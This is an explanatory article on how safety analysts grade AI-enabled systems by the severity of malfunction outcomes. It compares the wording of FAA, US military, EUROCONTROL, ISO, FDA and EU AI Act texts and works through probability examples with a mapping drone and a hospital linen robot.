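# Grading AI-Enabled Systems by the Worst Probable Outcome of a Malfunction

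## Why analysts grade a system by the harm its failure could do

In safety analysis, analysts work out how a machine could hurt someone and what its makers must do about it. Before anyone decides how much testing the machine needs, the analysts grade how bad the harm from a malfunction could be. Makers of aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants work this way. Analysts now also grade AI-enabled systems, which are machines or services in which a learned or otherwise AI-based component affects what the whole does. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, gives vehicles with automated driving as one example. A single malfunction can have many outcomes, so the grade depends on which outcome the analysts pick.

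Suppose a four-kilogram drone is photographing farmland beside a motorway for a mapping firm. It navigates with a camera and a neural network, a program that learns from example images, to work out its position from the ground below. Over a flooded field, the network mistakes reflected cloud for ground, gets the position wrong and the drone veers off course. Most probably it crashes in the mud and breaks. It could also bruise a walker's shoulder, or hit someone's head and kill them. Or it could fall through a windscreen on the motorway and cause a pile-up.

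### From malfunction to harm

The malfunction is the behaviour that departs from what the designers intended, in this case the wrong position estimate. The *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), the handbook of the air traffic arm of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the term more narrowly for air traffic equipment. It calls a service that stops a "loss of function" and uses "malfunction" only for a service that continues inaccurately. For grading the drone, a camera that stops working and one that receives deceptive input both count as malfunctions, since either can send the drone off course.

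The hazard is the condition that can lead to harm, in this case a drone that is flying out of control but has not yet hurt anyone. Severity is how bad a given harm is, and agencies publish scales for it. The scale in the FAA's Safety Risk Management Guidance of June 2024 has five levels, and each of the drone's four possible outcomes falls on a different one.

| What happens | What else has to go wrong | Severity level |
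|---|---|---|
| The drone breaks in an empty field | Nothing | Minimal |
| It bruises a bystander | Someone stands in its path | Minor |
| It kills a bystander | It strikes the head hard enough | Hazardous |
| It causes a pile-up with three or more deaths | It reaches the motorway, hits a car, and the drivers behind cannot stop | Catastrophic |

A serious injury would be graded major, the remaining level. The broken drone counts as minimal because the scale covers damage to an unmanned aircraft only if the aircraft weighs at least 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms). Scales differ even within one agency. The air traffic manual grades any accident with at least one fatality as catastrophic, so the bystander's death would be one level higher on that scale.

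Likelihood is how often an event or harm occurs, and it means little without a unit. FAA analysts divide the number of times an effect occurs by the number of flight hours in which it could have occurred. An effect with a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour would occur about 150 times in a year with 15 million such hours.

Risk combines severity and likelihood. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term for both rare catastrophes, such as a reactor meltdown, and frequent, moderate harms, such as car crashes. The worst outcome does not always carry the most risk. If a drone causes bruises often enough and pile-ups rarely enough, the bruises may be the bigger problem for its operator, and the two problems will need different remedies.

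Analysts find hazards through hazard analysis, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes as the step that identifies circumstances, in the system and its environment together, that could lead to harm. Its example is an aircraft that pitches nose-down without a command. The definition includes the environment because that is where a machine does its damage. A drone with a flawed network, for example, threatens almost nobody over open sea. For this reason, the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own.

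A team of engineers and operators goes through the system and records each hazard with its causes and effects. The FAA manual lists several techniques for this. Failure mode and effect analysis traces how the failure of a part would affect the whole system. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of faults and human errors that could cause it.

Missing a hazard when setting safety requirements can be fatal. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, software-related crashes of modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, and none happened because engineers failed to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a piece of flight-control software whose requirements did not address the likelihood and hazards of one faulty sensor.

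### What the grade decides

Analysts use the hazard analysis to assign each malfunction or hazard a single severity level, called its severity grade. The grade helps direct effort to where a failure would do the most harm. *Hazard Severity*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, illustrates this with a software fault that may cause an overdose in an infusion pump but would only spoil a page in an office printer.

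Analysts use the grade to set a system's integrity level, which specifies how reliable the system must be and how rigorously it must be developed. Some standards base the level on the graded consequences alone, and others also include likelihood. Safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the National Academies suggest SIL 1 for the traffic lights at an intersection and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. A higher level typically means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation. Aviation and the car industry use letters instead, but the most demanding level is A in aviation and D for cars. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives an airbag that inflates for no reason as an example of a D. The paper also notes that integrity levels have numerical failure rates, but that choosing a system's level is much harder to quantify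 and industries do it differently.

The more critical a system is, the more independent its reviewers must be from its developers, both technically and organisationally. Higher grades also require more documentation. In the FAA's air traffic arm, a change that cannot add hazards may need only a written description and an explanation of why it is harmless. A complex change usually goes before a panel, which must justify in writing the severity it assigns to each effect.

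Bloomfield and Rushby say that critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and argue that they need different methods of development and justification. One target they quote is a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. A firm that makes mapping drones would struggle to produce evidence of that kind, so too high a grade can keep a useful drone on the ground. But the people underneath it can be left with too little protection if the grade is too low.

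### Which outcome sets the grade

The drone could earn any of four grades, then, depending on how its analysts choose among the endings.

The worst conceivable outcome is the most severe harm that the malfunction could lead to through any imaginable chain of events. For the drone, this is at least the pile-up, and it could be worse if one of the lorries carried fuel and the fire reached a coach. If analysts graded systems by this outcome, almost any machine that moves near people would get the top grade.

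The most likely outcome is the one with the highest probability once the malfunction has happened. Farmland is mostly empty, so the drone would most likely crash in a field, and its grade would be minimal. Even for machines that occasionally kill people, the most likely outcome is often no harm.

The worst probable outcome lies between these. It is the most severe harm whose probability, given the malfunction, reaches a chosen cut-off. Analysts ignore less probable harms when they set the grade. "Probable" does not have to mean more likely than not. With a cut-off of one malfunction in a hundred, the worst probable outcome for the drone over farmland might be a bruise, but with a cut-off of one in ten thousand, it might be a death. The grade therefore depends partly on someone's choice of cut-off, as well as on facts about the drone and the field.

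Most safety standards use a different phrase, "worst credible", which often does not mean the same as "worst probable". The FAA's air traffic analysts consider an effect credible if it is reasonable to expect it under the stated conditions within the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system, which the agency takes to be 30 years. In its manual, the agency warns that a possible effect is not necessarily credible, so analysts may exclude the pile-up with the fuel lorry. But it also acknowledges that the worst credible effect is often very unlikely.

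If one uncontrolled drone descent in a thousand kills someone, few people would call a death probable after any one descent. But if a national fleet suffers five thousand such descents over 30 years, its regulator should expect about five deaths, so a death is credible. The FAA's 2024 guidance sets an even lower threshold. It lets analysts drop an effect only when its probability is below one in 100 billion, so they must consider some effects that hardly anyone would call probable.

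Two careful teams could also grade by the worst credible outcome and still disagree, because definitions differ on whether to count existing safeguards. IEEE defines severity as the worst credible consequence if the hazard occurs "without any protective intervention", while the FAA has its analysts take existing controls into account. If the drone carries a parachute, analysts would ignore it under the IEEE definition but give credit for it under the FAA method, provided the parachute has been shown to work.

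### What a learned component changes

Engineers can list the ways a conventional part fails, such as a motor stopping, jamming or running too fast, and follow each to its outcomes. They can't easily do this for the drone's neural network, because its developers trained it on images instead of writing rules for recognising ground. The training data therefore serves as the specification, as the National Academies explain, and it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. A network can also learn to rely on the wrong feature. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear.

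A system can also fail without any part breaking. Over the flooded field, the camera delivers a sharp picture and the processor executes every instruction correctly, but the network still gives the wrong position. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for risks that arise when a system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) likewise extends hazard analysis beyond malfunctions in the narrow sense to include unintended functions and sound parts that interact badly.

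*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the methods used to set integrity levels for ordinary electronics will also work for AI. An integrity level depends on the consequences of faulty behaviour, and analysts already treat the controller as a black box when they set one. On this basis, an assistance system that a human can always override normally needs no integrity level, but an autonomous driving system does.

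The argument holds for the worst conceivable outcome, because the drone's weight, speed and range limit the damage it can do, whatever steers it. It is weaker for the worst probable outcome, which depends on how often each kind of wrong answer leads to each kind of harm. Engineers cannot list in advance the kinds of wrong answer a learned component might give. Malfunctions could also cluster at the hours when they do the most damage, because low sun that blinds the drone's camera also dazzles drivers on the motorway.

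When assessors lack a detailed understanding of how a learned component works, testing only partly fills the gap. They treat the component as a closed box and use methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods provide very low confidence.

### Keeping the failure rate out of the grade

How often the drone's vision system fails is a separate question from how much harm a failure does. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a convenient notation for the difference. It multiplies three quantities:

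P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S]

P(F) is the probability of a stated kind of failure in one exposure, such as one flight. P(H | F) is the probability that a stated category of harm follows that failure, and E[S] is the expected severity of that harm. A vision system that fails on one flight in a million has a very small P(F), but if it fails over a crowd, P(H | F) may be large.

Analysts who grade by the worst probable outcome consider the probability of each harm given a failure, P(H | F), and the severity of that harm, but not the probability of the failure itself, P(F). The FAA's wording goes further, requiring air traffic analysts to determine severity before likelihood and independently of it. This seems to conflict with the agency's own test of whether an outcome is credible, which depends on what it is reasonable to expect. The two are consistent if analysts use a rough judgement of likelihood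 only to decide whether to include an outcome. Its severity rating then doesn't change with its likelihood, so a death is rated equally severe whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

A practical reason to leave P(F) out is that the grade determines how much evidence the drone's maker must produce that malfunctions are rare. If the maker could lower the grade by assuming that they are rare, the drone would avoid the tests meant to check that assumption. A parachute or a route over empty land can properly lower the grade, at least where analysts give credit for such controls, because each reduces the harm a malfunction would do. A better-trained network mainly makes malfunctions less frequent, which lowers the risk but not the grade, unless the drone also fails in a less harmful way.

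## Which outcome standards and AI rules tell analysts to grade

Safety standards and AI rules rarely contain the terms "worst conceivable" or "worst probable". Their drafters use words such as "can", "could", "credible", "usual" and "probable", and the choice of word determines which outcome analysts grade. Two teams that agree on every fact about a robot can therefore give it different grades if they follow different standards or rules.

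The wording has also changed over time. The US military and the FAA have replaced "credible" with wider tests in their main texts, while the FDA has narrowed its wording for medical devices from "could" to "probable".

### The US military standard loses the word "credible"

MIL-STD-882C, the January 1993 edition of the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, tied severity to the "worst credible mishap" that a hazard could cause. The department uses "mishap" to mean an unplanned event that kills, injures or does damage. An analyst using this edition could leave out a chain of events that nobody would reasonably expect, however severe the outcome.

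Edition D, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), replaced it in February 2000. Edition D required analysts to determine the "potential negative impact" of each hazard on people, equipment, the public and the environment. "Potential" sets no lower limit on probability. The word "credible" remained only in the guidance at the back, which described the severity categories as a measure of the "most reasonable credible mishap".

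The standard left room for argument about which outcomes to grade. Its general requirements made the severity tables at the back the default, but the phrase about credible mishaps was in the guidance around those tables. If a contract cited the standard without naming particular paragraphs, only the general requirements applied. A contractor who wanted to exclude a far-fetched fatal outcome could cite the guidance, while a programme office that wanted to include it could cite the word "potential".

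Edition E, from 2012, uses the wider wording in both places. A hazard is catastrophic if it "could result in" death, and analysts choose the category by identifying the potential for death or injury. Read literally, this wording makes a hazard catastrophic if it could kill one person. Edition E is still current. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*, a catalogue entry, lists it with one change, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* gives 27 September 2023 as the date of the text. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to it in safety instructions of 1 May.

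Analysts probably still leave out the most far-fetched outcomes, because a scale on which almost every vehicle is rated catastrophic doesn't help them set priorities. The standard also reduces the effect of a high severity rating by combining severity with probability afterwards.

But the category itself also affects the choice of safeguard. In edition D, the Department of Defense told programmes to avoid relying on warnings or written advice alone to control a catastrophic or critical hazard. If a possible death puts a machine in one of those categories, its makers should look for a better safeguard than a warning label, even if the death is improbable.

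### The FAA replaces "credible" with a number

The FAA (2017) used to define an effect as something that had already happened or the "credible predicted outcome" of a hazard. It gave no figure for "credible". Analysts could ignore an outcome if its probability was low enough by the standards of their own branch of the agency, so two branches could use different thresholds.

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) replaces "credible" in the definition with the cut-off of one in 100 billion. It also widens the definition of a hazard. In 2017, a hazard was a condition that "could foreseeably" cause or contribute to an aircraft accident. The definition now includes any condition or object with the "potential" to do so, and it also covers lesser incidents.

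The agency gives no unit for the one-in-100-billion figure, although its likelihood scale is per flight hour. If the figure is also per flight hour, an outcome exactly at the cut-off would happen about once every 10,000 years in the FAA's reference case of 10 million flight hours a year.

A second rule makes it even harder to drop an outcome. If an analysis rests largely on expert judgement, the FAA does not let the team assign a likelihood below its "improbable" category, whose lower limit of one in 10 billion per flight hour is ten times the cut-off for dropping an outcome. A panel therefore needs measurements or a calculation to dismiss a possible death, even if its members agree that it will never happen. For a new AI-enabled aircraft with few flight hours, the FAA's test may in practice come close to grading the worst conceivable outcome.

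Analysts may also grade an outcome that has never happened. If a hazard has caused near misses, such as aircraft coming too close together, they may use those events to predict effects at every level of severity.

One word in the severity scale has caused confusion. In the 2023 policy, each level above minimal describes an "expected unintentional effect", such as three or more deaths. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024) presents the same scale but uses "unexpected unintentional effect". If "expected" meant that analysts should grade only harms they think will happen, this change would reverse the test. More likely, the numerical cut-off determines which harms analysts grade, and neither word is meant to.

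The policy applies to safety issues that affect more than one branch of the agency. A branch that handles an issue alone may keep its own method, and the air traffic arm still grades by what is credible over a 30-year system lifetime. The two methods can lead to different decisions. For example, a fatal effect with a likelihood of one in 10 billion per flight hour has about a 3 per cent chance of happening even once over 30 years of 10 million flight hours each. An air traffic panel could reasonably call that effect not credible, but a team working under the 2023 policy would have to assess it.

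Even in the FAA's air traffic arm, a potential hazard is enough to start the analysis, and the "credible" test applies only later, when a panel decides how severe the effects are. For some small local changes, the FAA allows a shortened review by local experts. If any of them identifies a potential for the change to introduce a hazard, the person proposing it must call a full panel.

### EUROCONTROL's worst credible case

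EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, kept "credible" and tried to explain it in its *Functional Hazard Assessment*, a guide to the first stage of a safety assessment. The guide defines "worst" as the most unfavourable conditions, such as extremely heavy traffic or extreme weather. "Credible" means that it is not unreasonable to expect that combination of conditions within the system's operational lifetime.

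Under these definitions, if an air traffic controller's screen goes blank, analysts should assume it happens on a stormy evening with full airspace, during the phase of flight when it would matter most. They generally don't need to assume that an unrelated radio failure happens at the same time, but they may study such combinations separately and set extra requirements if a combination is probable.

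EUROCONTROL acknowledges that "credible" is partly subjective. It considered "realistic" and "reasonable" but kept "credible" because people were already using it. It asks analysts to limit the subjectivity by writing down their reasons and using data from the field.

The guide also distinguishes the worst credible case from the worst case. For many air traffic hazards the worst case is an accident, but there may be so many safeguards between the hazard and the accident that the accident is extremely unlikely. EUROCONTROL therefore wants analysts to look for the effect that contributes most to risk, considering both severity and likelihood. If an accident is improbable, a European analyst can grade the hazard by a serious incident instead. An American analyst doesn't consider likelihood when rating severity, and so must rate the accident separately unless it falls below the cut-off.

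This narrower test applies only to grading. EUROCONTROL's analysts look for hazards more broadly, in brainstorming sessions where nobody may criticise an idea. The guide describes one such exercise for a large airport that wanted taxiing aircraft to cross an active runway. The analysts collected about 100 hazards from two sessions and from incident databases. The largest risks came from hazards that a methodical check of the equipment would probably have missed, such as a pilot who gets lost and enters the runway by accident. Even a perfect alerting system and a perfect controller would not have reduced those risks much, and the airport's planners later developed a simpler layout with fewer crossings. A team that considered only probable events from the start might never have listed the lost pilot as a hazard.

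Analysts can still disagree about the class of an effect. EUROCONTROL's *Severity Classification Scheme* lists several indicators, including the controllers' workload, the number of aircraft exposed and the time available to recover, which may indicate different classes. Analysts may start with the most severe of these classes, but the guidance warns that this "may be over-conservative" if the milder indicators matter more. If a group cannot agree, it should record each view. Members usually disagree because they have made different unstated assumptions, which they may be able to identify by drawing an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences of events after the hazard.

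### Considering every effect

EUROCONTROL also offers a method that doesn't use a single outcome to represent a hazard. According to its guide, only a hazard's effects have a severity, not the hazard itself. For instance, a blank screen can have no effect, or it can lead to a loss of safe distance between two aircraft or to a collision.

In this method, the analysts list every effect, give each one a severity class and calculate the probability that the hazard leads to it. Each class has a target, which is the highest acceptable frequency for effects of that severity. The analysts then work out how often the hazard itself may occur:

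highest acceptable hazard frequency = smallest value of (target for the effect ÷ probability of the effect, given the hazard)

The recommended targets for an air traffic provider include one accident per billion flight hours and one serious incident per million. Suppose a hazard leads to an accident once in 100,000 occurrences and to a serious incident once in ten. The accident target would allow the hazard once every 10,000 flight hours, but the serious-incident target would allow it only once every 100,000. The stricter limit applies, so in this case the required reliability depends on the less severe effect, and an analyst who considered only the accident would allow the hazard ten times too often.

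*Functional Hazard Assessment* acknowledges that the calculation is difficult. Analysts cannot always work out the probabilities, especially when a safeguard depends on people or software, and they may struggle to list every sequence of events. A learned component makes both problems worse because its wrong outputs are unpredictable.

Grading by the worst credible effect is quicker, but it gives every hazard in a class the same frequency limit, which implicitly assumes that each is equally likely to lead to its worst credible effect. If that is wrong, engineers will build some systems to a needlessly high standard and others to one that is too low. EUROCONTROL says an organisation finds out which only after years of monitoring. In a third, intermediate method, experts estimate the probability of each effect instead of calculating it, and a matrix converts severity and probability into one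 of four levels of criticality. In the guide's example matrix, which uses invented numbers, an accident that almost always follows the hazard gets the top level, while one that follows less than once in a million occurrences of the hazard gets the third.

Whichever method analysts use, the way they describe a hazard can change the result. One of EUROCONTROL's examples splits the loss of a function by duration. A loss of more than two minutes is class 2, one of ten seconds to two minutes is class 3, and one of under ten seconds is class 4, where class 1 is the most severe. The split is useful if the durations have different effects. The FAA warns against splitting hazards that have similar causes, controls and effects, because a team can end up with several low-risk hazards in place of one serious one.

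### What machinery makers grade

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, requires designers to consider both the most likely severity of harm from each hazard and the highest foreseeable severity, even if its probability is low. For example, the designer of a robot arm might find that a collision usually bruises a worker's forearm but could fracture a skull, and would have to consider both.

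The requirement to consider both probable and foreseeable harm only postpones the choice between them. A designer who needs a single grade must still decide which of the two injuries should set it.

ISO 13849 comes closer to specifying which outcome to grade. It covers the parts of a control system that keep people safe, such as the circuit that stops a robot when someone opens its cage. Designers classify an injury as slight if it normally heals, and as serious if it normally does not or if it kills. They decide by considering the "usual consequences of accidents" and normal healing. Bruises and uncomplicated cuts are slight, and an amputation is serious. Like the car industry's ISO 26262, the standard then combines severity with people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding harm.

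The usual consequence of an accident is different from the most likely outcome of a malfunction. If a press closes without a command, most of the time nobody has a hand in it, so the most likely outcome is no injury. But when someone is hurt, the injury is usually a crushed hand. ISO 13849 bases severity on that injury and accounts for the empty presses through exposure, so the press gets the serious grade. A rule based on the most likely outcome of a malfunction would have made the press look harmless.

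### Medical software and AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades the software in medical devices, including those that use AI, to decide how much documentation a maker must submit. Under its 2005 guidance, software was in the top group if a failure or hidden flaw "could directly result in death or serious injury". In 2023 the FDA replaced the groups with two levels. A device needs the higher one, called enhanced documentation, if a failure or flaw could present a hazardous situation with a "probable risk of death or serious injury". Makers assess the risk as if their safeguards were absent. At the higher level, they must include a detailed software design and records of tests on the program's parts as well as on the whole.

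The newer wording is close to grading by the worst probable outcome. The higher level applies if the flaw could create the hazardous situation and death or serious injury is a probable risk of that situation. Because the flaw only has to be capable of creating the situation, a maker cannot avoid the higher level by arguing that its software rarely fails.

Suppose an AI program moves brain scans with signs of a stroke to the top of a radiologist's queue. If it misses one, the scan stays in its normal place, and the delay could kill the patient. That possibility may have been enough under the 2005 wording. Under the 2023 wording, the maker would ask how long scans usually wait. The maker could argue that death is not a probable result of the miss if the hospital reads every scan within minutes, but not if scans often wait overnight. The FDA gives no percentage for "probable", so two makers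 could reach different answers from the same waiting times.

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an AI system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and must be checked by an outside body. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act has no severity scale for grading the outcome of a malfunction.

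A vision system that stops lift doors from closing on passengers performs a safety function, so it qualifies regardless of what injuries its failure could cause. The second part of the definition is harder to apply. It gives no probability for "endangers" and does not distinguish a bruise from a death, which suggests that any possible injury is enough. But people do not normally say that something endangers them if the chance of harm is tiny. The Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A manufacturer could use that definition to argue that a remote possibility does not count, though a regulator could reply that the definition of a safety component refers to danger, not risk. On the wording alone, the test is closer to whether a malfunction can cause harm than to whether it probably will.

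The AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, explicitly bases grades on what can happen. Developers and auditors use it to examine an AI application in six areas, including fairness, reliability, and safety and security. They first grade how much protection each area needs as low, medium or high. The safety grade is high if people can be injured. If an area is graded low, developers may skip its detailed examination as long as they explain why.

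The table compares the main texts. The last column gives the outcome to grade under the most natural reading of each text, though analysts may grade a different one in practice.

| Text | Wording | Outcome meant |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882C, 1993 | "Worst credible mishap" | Worst credible |
| Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882D, 2000 | "Potential negative impact" in the requirements, "most reasonable credible mishap" in the guidance | Conceivable in one place, credible in the other |
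| MIL-STD-882E, current | "Could result in" death | Worst conceivable |
| FAA, 2017 policy | "Credible predicted outcome" | Credible |
| FAA, 2023 policy | Potential outcome with a probability of at least one in 100 billion | Every outcome above a very low cut-off |
| EUROCONTROL, *Functional Hazard Assessment*, standard method | "Worst credible case" | The credible effect that adds most to risk |
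| EUROCONTROL, same guide, alternative method | All effects with their probabilities | No single outcome |
| ISO 12100 | Most likely severity, and the highest that can be foreseen | Most likely and worst foreseeable together |
| ISO 13849 | "Usual consequences of accidents" | Typical injury once an accident happens |
| FDA, 2023 guidance | "Probable risk of death or serious injury" | Worst probable |
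| EU AI Act, 2024 | Failure "endangers" people or property | Any real danger, with no stated probability |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | People can be injured | Worst conceivable |

### "Could", "would" and "probable"

Where a standard uses "could", "can" or "potential", a harm counts if any physically possible sequence of events leads to it from the malfunction. An engineer needs to show only one such sequence, without data on how often it happens. Ruling out the harm is much harder because the engineer has to rule out every sequence, which in practice usually means changing the machine so that it lacks the energy, speed or reach to do the harm.

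When a standard uses "would", analysts assume the malfunction happens and judge what follows. The FDA uses the word in its reporting rules, which require a manufacturer to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer can't avoid reporting by arguing that a repeat is improbable, only by arguing that a repeat would be unlikely to cause or contribute to such harm. Without "be likely to", the test would sound close to requiring certainty, and a manufacturer might report only the faults that almost always injure someone.

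"Probable" is the most troublesome of these words because lawyers and engineers use it differently. In a civil court, a fact is usually probable if it is more likely than not, while engineers may use the word for a range of frequencies. In its 2017 scale for commercial aviation, the FAA called an event "probable" if it expected the event to happen one to ten times a year across the whole system. On that scale, death would be a probable effect of a malfunction that caused five fatal accidents a year, even if a lawyer would call death from any single malfunction very improbable.

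Drafters who use "probable" therefore need to specify whether the probability applies to one malfunction, one machine or a whole fleet over its lifetime, and how high it has to be. "Credible" needs similar clarification, which the FAA's air traffic arm and EUROCONTROL partly provide by referring to a system's lifetime. "Could" requires neither a scope nor a threshold, which helps explain why drafters like it for new technology with little accident data.

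### One robot, two grades

A hypothetical 40-kilogram robot carries clean linen along hospital corridors at walking pace. It uses a camera and a neural network to recognise people and stop for them. It malfunctions when the network fails to recognise someone and the robot keeps going. In this example, its maker has good figures for 1,000 such malfunctions. In 900 of them the person steps aside, and in another 80 the robot touches someone without hurting them. In 19 the person is bruised, and in one the person falls and breaks a hip.

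Under the Fraunhofer wording, the robot's grade for safety is high because people can be injured. If "can be" were replaced with "will probably be", the robot would lose its high grade, because nobody is hurt in 98 per cent of malfunctions.

The same substitution changes what ISO 13849 requires. A designer who grades by what an accident can do would rate the injury serious because of the broken hip. One who follows the standard and grades by the usual consequence would rate it slight, because 19 of the 20 injuries are bruises. If people are often in the corridor and can usually get out of the way, a serious rating requires performance level d on the standard's scale from a to e, which means less than one dangerous failure of the safety function per million hours. A slight rating requires only level b, which allows up to one per 100,000 hours.

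If the hospital moves the robot, its grade can also change under one wording but not the other. On a ward for frail patients, fewer people can step aside and more fall. Suppose 20 malfunctions in 1,000 now end in a broken hip instead of one. Under a "can" rule, the robot gets the same grade on both corridors, because a broken hip was possible all along. With a cut-off of one malfunction in 100, the broken hip would count on the ward but not in the first corridor. That grade reflects the danger more closely, but the hospital would have to regrade the robot whenever it changed the route, and someone would have to supply the figures.

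## How a severity grade is worked out from probabilities

The linen robot's maker had a finished list of outcomes, but most analysts have to build their own by tracing how a malfunction could lead to an injury and estimating a probability at each step.

### The chain from malfunction to harm

A malfunction, such as the mapping drone's wrong position estimate, may lead to a hazardous event, such as a loss of control, and that may lead to harm. The probabilities multiply:

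P(harm | malfunction) = P(hazardous event | malfunction) × P(harm | hazardous event)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the share of hazardous events that end in harm. If the malfunction can also hurt people by another route, analysts calculate the probability of harm by each route and add the results, without counting any accident twice.

They can divide a step further if they have data for its parts. Suppose one loss of control in 50 ends with the drone hitting someone. Of every 100 people hit, 25 are unhurt, 60 have minor injuries, 14 have serious injuries and one dies. All the drone figures in this section are invented. The probability of a death, given loss of control, is 1/50 × 1/100, or 0.0002.

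Each probability has to apply to the situations that follow from the previous step. The one in 50 should be based on the places and times in which drones lose control, which may differ from those of an average flight. If the vision network fails mostly on winter mornings, when few people are out walking, an average over the year will make the drone look more dangerous than it is.

Circumstances can also change the kind of harm. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of a car airbag that inflates for no reason. The consequences include both distraction and the blow if a person is driving, but only the blow matters if the car is driving itself. The paper also distinguishes near-collisions, where analysts mainly estimate the probability of a collision, from collisions, where they mainly estimate the consequences.

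Makers of medical devices use a similar chain. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* defines P1 as the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 as the probability that it leads to harm. A hazardous situation begins only when people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard. If a drone is out of control over open sea, for example, a hazardous event has occurred, but no person is in a hazardous situation yet.

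### Assuming that the software fails

Medical software makers often don't estimate how frequently their software fails. They assume that it has failed and ask only what follows.

In its 2023 guidance on device software, the FDA warns that the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate, and that an unrealistically low figure can lead a manufacturer to choose the wrong safeguards. In such cases, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer set the probability to 1 and concentrate on finding the failures that could create a hazardous situation.

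Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a pump by running a hundred of them until their bearings wear out, but software doesn't wear out. BSI's *Medical device software guidance on the application of ISO 14971* gives this as a reason not to concentrate on estimating probability, and adds that analysts most often need to evaluate software risks "on the severity of the harm alone". Read literally, that advice goes too far, because assuming that a failure has happened removes only the probability of failure from the calculation. Analysts still need to know how often the failure leads to each kind of harm.

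The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar for manufacturers, gives a hospital ventilator and a forehead thermometer as examples. If the ventilator's software fails to deliver breaths at the right time, the patient faces a probable risk of death or serious injury, so the FDA recommends the fuller documentation. A failure in the thermometer's software generally carries no such risk, so the basic level is enough. A wrong temperature reading could conceivably lead to a death, for example if a feverish child's parents decide not to call a doctor. But the FDA explains in a footnote to the guidance that it uses "probable" to exclude purely hypothetical risks. This suggests that a harm can count as probable even if it follows only a small share of failures.

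The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, made manufacturers apply the assumption too widely. They had to assume a 100 per cent probability of malfunction wherever a malfunction could lead to a hazard. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device manufacturers, gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medicine. If the program always does so, the patient's chance of taking the medicine depends on whether anyone notices the mistake, and the chance of a severe allergic reaction then depends on the patient. Johner puts the resulting probability of harm at between 1 per cent and somewhat less than 100 per cent, depending on the context. Few stand-alone programs would have an acceptable risk at that level.

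The IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) revised the rules for safety classification, the step that determines how rigorously a maker must develop the software. The assumption that the software is certain to fail now applies only to this step, so a maker can use a realistic failure rate when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Johner quotes a member of the working group as saying that this was always the intention. The 2015 text will probably apply for some time, because the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the second edition might not appear until 2029.

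Johner considers a failure probability of at most one in 100 per use defensible for new software that was developed by accepted methods and tested almost completely. This rule of thumb does not apply well to neural networks, because Johner counts testing as complete when the tests run nearly every line of code. Processing a single photograph may run nearly every line of an image-recognition network without showing how the network will respond to the next photograph.

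### The grading rule

Once analysts have a probability for each kind of harm, they can apply the rule for the worst probable outcome. The grade is the highest severity s for which

P(harm of at least s | malfunction) ≥ t

where t is the cut-off. Analysts start with the most severe level and work down, stopping at the first one whose probability reaches t. If no injury reaches it, the grade is "no injury".

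The table applies this to the drone, treating loss of control as the malfunction. The probabilities follow from the invented figures above.

| Outcome | Probability of exactly this outcome | Probability of this outcome or worse |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 0.985 | 1 |
| Minor injury | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Serious injury | 0.0028 | 0.003 |
| Death | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the drone's grade is minor, because 1.5 per cent of losses of control injure someone but only 0.3 per cent cause a serious injury or a death. With a cut-off of 0.1 per cent the grade is serious, and with 0.01 per cent it is fatal. The most likely outcome is no injury, at 98.5 per cent.

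The words "at least" prevent analysts from changing the grade by redrawing the scale. Suppose a team divides minor injuries into bruises, with a probability of 0.007, and cuts, with a probability of 0.005. Neither reaches 1 per cent, so a team that looked at each outcome separately would grade the drone as harmless. But the probability of a bruise or something worse is still 0.015, so the drone keeps an injury grade under the rule.

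Analysts can still change the grade by starting the chain at a different event. Suppose a backup sensor catches most wrong position estimates, so that only one in five leads to a loss of control. The probability of each outcome given a wrong estimate is then a fifth of its probability given a loss of control: 0.003 for any injury, 0.0006 for a serious injury or death, and 0.00004 for death. The grade drops by one level at each of the three cut-offs. Both calculations are correct, but they grade different malfunctions. A standard that sets a cut-off therefore also has to specify which event the probability is conditional on. Otherwise, a manufacturer can choose an early event that is usually harmless.

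The rule requires probabilities for the harms but only a ranking of their severity, so nobody has to decide how many broken arms are as bad as a death.

### Pairing the worst harm with the wrong frequency

After grading the drone, its analysts may want to know how much risk it poses, and for that they need to know how often it loses control. Suppose this happens once per 10,000 flight hours. The rate of deaths is

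1/10,000 × 0.0002 = 2 deaths per 100 million flight hours

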